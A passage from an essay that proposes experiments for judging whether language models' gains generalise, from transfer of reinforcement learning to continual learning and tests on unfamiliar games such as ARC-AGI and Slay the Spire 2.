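The most direct experiment is to give the same reinforcement learning to two networks, one pretrained on human language and the other on an equal amount of something else, such as step-by-step records of randomly generated programs running. Without pretraining, the second network would start with random weights and almost never produce anything to reward, so the comparison would be unfair. Choosing among 50,000 tokens at random, it would write a particular ten-token program about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

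If the network trained on language went on to learn new kinds of task much faster, including tasks that have little to do with words, that would support the view that language modelling teaches something general. If the other network did equally well, language would be one convenient source of practice among others. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had already become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without any text. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and there are no such rules for running a company. The published comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning don't settle this, because all those models were pretrained on language.

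A different experiment is needed to test whether training on checkable tasks improves work that can't be easily checked. A developer could train a model further only on mathematics and programming, then have experts compare its business plans and research proposals with the earlier version's, without knowing which model wrote which. Steady improvement would count heavily against Ruthenis's view. No improvement, despite large gains in mathematics, would support the idea of a chasm. Outsiders can't learn this by comparing successive public models, because companies also train them on human ratings of open-ended answers.

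Existing data can at least distinguish a delay from a barrier. If AI's horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, it is about five doublings behind (log₂ 33 ≈ 5). If it also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark horizon in about 18 months, and the sceptics would have found only a delay. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October, which favours a barrier or at least a far longer delay, though this finding covers only a few months at one company.

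To test whether a model can learn and keep a skill, researchers could remove a whole subject, such as general relativity, from its training data and then give it one textbook. A good graduate student can eventually use a textbook to solve problems that aren't in it, and can still do so a month later after studying other things. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it would have to rely on notes it had taken. If it could do research-level work that way, it would hardly matter that its weights hadn't changed. If it could only look up formulas, the sceptics would have identified a real limit.

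ARC-AGI-2 tests only the easy half of this, since each puzzle requires a new rule but the model doesn't have to retain it afterwards. Slay the Spire 2, a card game, is closer to the full test because players improve over many hours and there is less advice about it online than about the original game. Agents in one project won six games out of ten at the lowest difficulty, but none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with a program written specially for the game. Their true win rate at the higher level was therefore probably below 13 per cent (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). Cotra cautions that the agents probably had less practice than the human players she had in mind.

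Finally, researchers could test models in unfamiliar environments with only a generic program around them, the same one each time. The environments should be new, private and long enough that a model has to recover from its own mistakes. The standard ARC-AGI-3 results are the closest evidence so far, and they support the enthusiasts. Further success wouldn't prove Lunt wrong, because Lunt already expected models to beat many unfamiliar games by the end of 2027 and would still deny that they think deeply. It would count much more against Ruthenis, who predicted that LLMs would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the environments they had trained in.
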